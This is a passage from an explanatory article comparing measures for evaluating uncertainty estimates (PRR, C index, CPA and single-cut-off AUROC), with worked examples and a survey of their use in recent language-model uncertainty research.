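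Few systems would withhold five answers out of six, so some researchers stop the curve early. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when an AI agent should hand a decision to a larger model, stops at 50% rejection to prevent excessive rejection from inflating the quality scores. In the six-answer case, stopping there reverses the ranking of the two methods. Each row of the table covers a sixth of the range, so the first half is the top three rows. Over those rows, method A matches the perfect order and has a PRR of 1.00, while method B has a PRR of −0.01.

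The stopping point is therefore also a choice, like the cut-off. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve on one dataset and the first 30% on another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each. That is a reasonable basis, but PRR values from different papers may not be comparable as a result.

PRR also depends on the spacing of the grades. If a more generous grader gave the half-right answers c and d 0.85 and 0.80 instead of 0.6 and 0.5, the order of the answers would stay the same, so neither method's CPA would change. But over the full curve, method A's PRR would rise to 0.78 and method B's would fall to 0.46. Keeping the less accurate answers would no longer lower method A's PRR much, while method B would be rejecting good answers.

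As with the rank-calibration error, results without a cut-off still depend on the correctness function. On summarisation, Vashurin and colleagues found that conditional pointwise mutual information did far better than every other method when ROUGE-L measured quality, but methods that compare several sampled answers did best under AlignScore. On translation, methods that check whether sampled answers imply each other clearly did best under AlignScore, but no method clearly did best under COMET, a trained model that scores translations.

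### Choosing between them

| Measure | What it needs | What it ignores | What gets the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at one cut-off | A cut-off | Differences between answers on the same side of it | Every pair that the cut-off separates, equally |
| C index | Grades in a meaningful order | How far apart two grades are | Every pair with different grades, equally |
| CPA | Grades in a meaningful order | The size of the gaps between neighbouring grades | Pairs with many grades between them |
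| PRR | Grades that are meaningful to average, and a range of rejection rates | The model's overall quality | The most confident answers |

CPA suits a general comparison in which nobody knows how people will use the answers and only the order of the grades is reliable. PRR is better for a system that will withhold doubtful answers, if the evaluator knows roughly how many the system can withhold.

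A single cut-off is better when a real decision fixes it. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient will live another four years should, on the trial's figures, prefer bilirubin, because albumin's higher CPA partly reflects survival over periods that don't matter to that decision. A single cut-off is also better when the decision depends on a rare event. In CPA, a heavy-rain cut-off reached on only 1% of days has about 4% of the weight of a cut-off at the median, so a forecast could have an excellent CPA and still predict floods poorly.

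The ROC movie shows the result for each cut-off separately. Gneiting and Walz also suggest plotting AUROC against the cut-off, which would show where the curves for methods A and B cross.

### Use in language model research

PRR is now common in research on language model uncertainty, but not always in a form that avoids a cut-off. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 judging answer quality. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies it to graded scores for programs that turn sentences into diagrams of their meaning. But *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which studies teams of AI agents, calculates PRR from right-or-wrong labels. If those labels come from applying a cut-off to a graded score, the result still depends on that cut-off.

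*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) supplements AUROC with PRR in an appendix. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports PRR together with how often a system accepts a wrong answer, because PRR is designed to be largely unaffected by the model's accuracy, so a model that gives mostly wrong answers could still have a high PRR.

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of language models that mark students' work, uses the C index to test whether larger marking errors come with higher uncertainty. A mark that is wrong by three points therefore counts as worse than one that is wrong by one. The study also reports AUROC.

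CPA seems to be much rarer. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) uses it for satellite images, but its main link to language models is the TriviaQA reanalysis, which used CPA's successor. Right-or-wrong labels also remain common. *Circe* (November 2026), which introduces a way for models to check their own answers, still reported three measures that require each response to be labelled correct or incorrect, including AUROC.
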